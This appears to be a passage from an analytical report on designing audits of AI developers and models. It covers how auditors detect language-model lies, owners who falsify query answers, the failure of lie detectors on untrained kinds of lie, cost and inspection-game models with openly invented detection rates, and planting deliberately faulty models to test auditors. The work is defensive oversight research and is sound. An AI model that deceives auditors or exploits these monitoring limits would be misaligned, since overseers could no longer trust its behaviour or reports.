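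Their experiments show how much the second step depends on the first. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's access to the target model's internals, its number of queries and its size. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries usually cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Looking inside the model adds little here because the group averages are calculated from its outputs.

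The results were different for deception. In one task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, whatever their other resources. In another task, auditors had to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. They were scored on the probability of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer averaged 0.98.

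An owner who refuses to show a model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead. These would largely make up for the missing access in an audit of hiring rates, but they would be a poor substitute in a search for deception. Even full access may not reveal deception reliably, because the lie detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. The experiments also gave the auditors thousands of examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have, and the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny.

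### Three situations

Suppose an academic wants to know whether a video site gradually leads viewers towards extremist clips. Answering this requires the site's logs, which must track each viewer for months. The company that runs the site worries that sharing them would expose its users' private data and its trade secrets. The academic has no secrets to protect but may worry that the company will alter the logs.

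Remote questions address most of the site's fears, and a university can probably afford them. The site would normally have to add a lot of noise because of heavy users, but the academic's program can avoid this by reducing each viewer's history to one yes-or-no answer, such as whether the share of extremist clips rose over six months. Daily commitments to the log, and volunteers who record what the site shows them, would make faked data easier to detect. An enclave would cost more without removing any fear, unless the study also needed a hospital's records. If the site refuses to take part, the academic can rely only on the volunteers.

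A government with secret biology tests needs a different design. It wants to know what a model can do without its filters, so the audit must run on the bare model. The government fears that the owner will read the questions or supply a weaker model, and the owner fears that its weights will leak. Testing through a public interface would leave the filters on and expose the questions to the owner. A zero-knowledge audit would give a trustworthy score, but the owner would still have to see the questions.

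That leaves a shared enclave, preferably on a neutral host. The government would also need evidence that the weights' fingerprint matches that of the model customers use. If its experts want to improvise instead of running a fixed test, the approval process becomes a burden. Sending staff with security clearances to work on the owner's premises may then be better, but the government would have to accept that the owner could watch them.

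Two rival states might each want to know whether the other has trained a model larger than an agreed size. The audit would have to cover every large computing site in both countries, including any hidden ones. Each side fears theft, sabotaged equipment and secret training, and no single design addresses all three.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which spares smaller users.

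States could start with the layers that depend on people, which need the least preparation, and then add sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could learn within two years to classify what chips are doing from signals such as power draw. It calls access to code for international verification "extremely costly", so it makes sense to ask for code only when sensor readings look suspicious.

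Adding layers helps most if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But a state's security service might both intimidate whistleblowers and coach interviewees, and those two layers would then catch little more than one would alone.

### What a better audit is worth

The fourth step asks for the cheapest design that covers the fears, but covering them is a matter of degree. A simple model can compare the price of an audit with the harm it might prevent. Let $C$ be the audit's cost, $p$ the chance that the owner's claim is false, $d$ the chance that the audit detects a false claim, and $H$ the harm if it doesn't. The buyer should choose the level with the lowest total:

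$$C + p(1-d)H$$

The example below uses rough prices based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues and combines AAL-3 and AAL-4 into a single top level. The detection rates and the $50 million harm are invented.

| Level | Cost | Detection rate $d$ (invented) | Total if $p = 0.05$ | Total if $p = 0.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | $0 | 0 | $2.5m | $15m |
| AAL-1 | $0.45m | 0.3 | $2.2m | $10.95m |
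| AAL-2 | $1m | 0.6 | $2.0m | $7.0m |
| Top level | $4m | 0.9 | $4.25m | $5.5m |

AAL-2 is the better choice if the buyer mostly believes the owner; otherwise, the top level is better. Both columns use the same prices, detection rates and harm, so the choice changes only because of the buyer's distrust.

The ranking depends only on the product $pH$, the expected harm without an audit. With these figures, no audit is best when $pH$ is below $1.5 million, AAL-1 from there to about $1.8 million, AAL-2 up to $10 million, and the top level above that. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic at $1 billion in property damage. For a harm of that size, the top level is worth buying once the chance of a false claim exceeds 1%. Nobody can buy that level yet, so a very distrustful buyer can't get the audit that ranks best in the model.

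The result at $p = 0.05$ is sensitive to the assumed detection rates. If AAL-2 detected 50% of false claims instead of 60%, its total would be $2.25 million and AAL-1 would have the lower total. No one has measured these rates, so the model is better for showing what a buyer needs to estimate than for choosing between two designs with close totals.

The choice of level also depends on whose harm the buyer counts. Suppose the owner pays for the audit and would bear only a fifth of the $50 million. At $p = 0.05$, its expected loss is $0.5 million, so it would prefer no audit. At $p = 0.3$, its expected loss is $3 million and it would choose AAL-2, although the top level is better when everyone's losses are counted. This is one reason to let someone other than the owner choose the level.

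Costs and detection rates also vary with what the auditor examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits as the lowest on all three. By the paper's figures, major releases come about every 110 days, so a buyer might need to repeat a model audit three times a year. A buyer with little money may get longer-lasting results from a governance audit, such as checking who can halt a release, but that won't reveal what the model can do.

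### Mistakes, lies and deterrence

A single value of $d$ hides the difference between mistakes and lies. The two cheaper levels are much better at finding mistakes. Suppose the detection rates for deliberate deception are 0, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three levels (also invented). If there is a 15% chance that the owner is lying, and the harm is again $50 million, the totals are:

| Level | Total with the original detection rates | Total if every false claim is a lie |
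| --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| AAL-1 | $5.7m | $7.95m |
| AAL-2 | $4.0m | $7.75m |
| Top level | $4.75m | $5.5m |

A buyer who worries only that the owner will lie would be better off with no audit than with either of the cheaper levels. Those levels may be even worse than this suggests, because a clean report could persuade people to rely on a dishonest owner more than they otherwise would.

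The model also holds $p$ fixed, but an owner who expects an audit may take more care. In the Gujarat experiment, plants polluted less once their auditors had reasons to report honestly. If the prospect of an AAL-2 audit cut $p$ from 0.3 to 0.1, AAL-2's total with the original rates would fall from $7 million to $3 million, which is less than the price of the top level alone. Such a drop in $p$ is plausible for careless owners but less so for liars, who have little reason to fear an audit that catches one lie in ten.

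Inspection games model how such an owner and an auditor respond to each other. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s and covers later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

Suppose an owner gains $G$ from a lie that nobody detects and pays a penalty $F$ if the auditor catches it. The auditor examines a share $a$ of claims, chosen at random. Lying doesn't pay if

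$$a\,d \ge \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

With a gain of $20 million and a penalty of $80 million, the auditor has to catch at least 20% of lies to deter lying. AAL-2 catches only 10% of the lies it examines, so it falls short even if it covers every claim. The top level can reach 20% by examining one claim in four, at an average cost of $1 million per claim, the same as an AAL-2 audit of every claim. Occasional strong audits can therefore deter lying where frequent weak ones can't. But Brundage and colleagues designed the top levels as continuous oversight, so a regulator would need a version that it could start at short notice.

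Deterrence also needs a serious penalty. If the penalty were $1 million, Illinois's maximum for a first missed audit, the auditor would have to catch 95% of lies to cancel out a gain of $20 million. None of the levels in the example catches that many.

### Why auditors should commit to a random schedule

If every owner is honest, an auditor who is short of money will be tempted to stop looking, and lying will then pay again. When neither side can commit in advance, the game settles where the auditor is indifferent between auditing and saving the money. With a $4 million audit that catches 80% of lies and prevents $50 million of harm each time it catches one, this happens when owners lie about 10% of the time:

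$$\frac{C}{dH} = \frac{4}{0.8 \times 50} = 0.1$$

The penalty doesn't appear in this formula. A larger penalty lets the auditor audit less often but doesn't change the rate of lying. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect, known as the "paradox of penalties", in its model of AI oversight.

The auditor can escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate and keeping it even when everyone seems honest. A law that requires audits does this better than an auditor's promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits and an inspected party who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as visits remain.

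Selling a fixed number of audits may leave the owner free to cheat after the last one. For example, an inspector might have one visit to make in a year of four quarters, with a penalty equal to the gain from one violation. In von Stengel's solution without commitment, the inspector visits in the first quarter with probability 1/5. As long as no visit has happened, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. The owner can still expect to keep 60% of the gain, for example by waiting until the visit is over and then cheating. A second visit reduces this to 27%.

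An auditor could instead draw lots every quarter, with a one-in-four chance of a visit each time. The average is still one visit a year, but the owner can never rule out another visit. But about 32% of years ($0.75^4$) would pass without a visit, which might be hard to explain to whoever pays for the audits.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. The book recommends improving detection rather than adding auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. In this example, though, perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%.

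### Which claims should trigger an audit

An auditor can save more by basing the decision to investigate on the owner's report. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models a firm that knows its profit and an investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. When the contract can't use chance, the best arrangement under Townsend's assumptions resembles a bond. The firm normally pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits it only if it reports that it did too badly to pay.

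The auditor investigates when a firm's report would save it money. For an AI company, the equivalent is a claim that a new model is not dangerous enough to need expensive safeguards. A company has little to gain from falsely saying that its model does need them, so the auditor can usually accept that report and spend the money elsewhere.

Townsend then shows that the investor can do better by auditing only some reports of bad profits, chosen at random. The threat of an audit can still keep the firm honest, and the investor saves most of the cost. Suppose ten AI companies report on their models, and six admit that they have crossed the threshold. If a regulator gives each of the other four a one-in-four chance of a $4 million audit, it will spend $4 million on average, compared with $40 million for auditing all ten.

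Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. AI audits are much less reliable, particularly when they test whether a model would deceive its auditors. An honest company may also be wrong about its own model, and penalties can't deter a mistake the company doesn't know it is making. A regulator that uses triggered audits to catch lies therefore still needs some routine testing to catch errors.

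### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and suggests three steps for deciding who should audit. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, which depends on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the difficulty of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. The second is to ask who has, or could efficiently build up, the staff and skills for the number of audits needed. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

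The study's cases mostly follow this pattern. Public bodies do much of the auditing in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, where failures can be catastrophic and there are few firms. Private bodies do most of it for radio devices and company accounts, because there are too many for a government to check. But the study records who audits in each industry without measuring how well the audits work, and nine cases can't show that this arrangement is best.

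Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, security and standard black-box tests. On this view, the government with secret biology tests should run them itself, while a private firm could check whether a developer followed its release rules.

The recommendation comes with an estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of auditing staff, and that some tests may need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Testing six developers for four threats at once could therefore take 288 people. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments have enough expertise and can move fast enough. They want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors. It could withdraw their accreditation,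 and the government would approve its standards.

Private groups such as METR currently get the deepest access that any American developer gives, which is the reverse of what Stein and colleagues advise for critical risks. Relying on these groups is probably sensible while they have the expertise. Letting developers choose them is harder to defend. Stein and colleagues consider auditors chosen by the audited company suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither is yet true of frontier AI, but Illinois still allows developers to choose their auditors.

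A government with a small staff could appoint private auditors and use its own experts to check them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by the economist Rahman that deliberately planted violations can keep a monitor honest. The government could train a model with a hidden fault, give it to an auditor among the real ones, and see whether the auditor reports the fault. This test would have a known right answer, which audits of a model's behaviour usually lack. If an auditor finds only 30% of faults in such trials, the government can also replace an invented value of $d$ with a measured one, at least for faults like those it planted.
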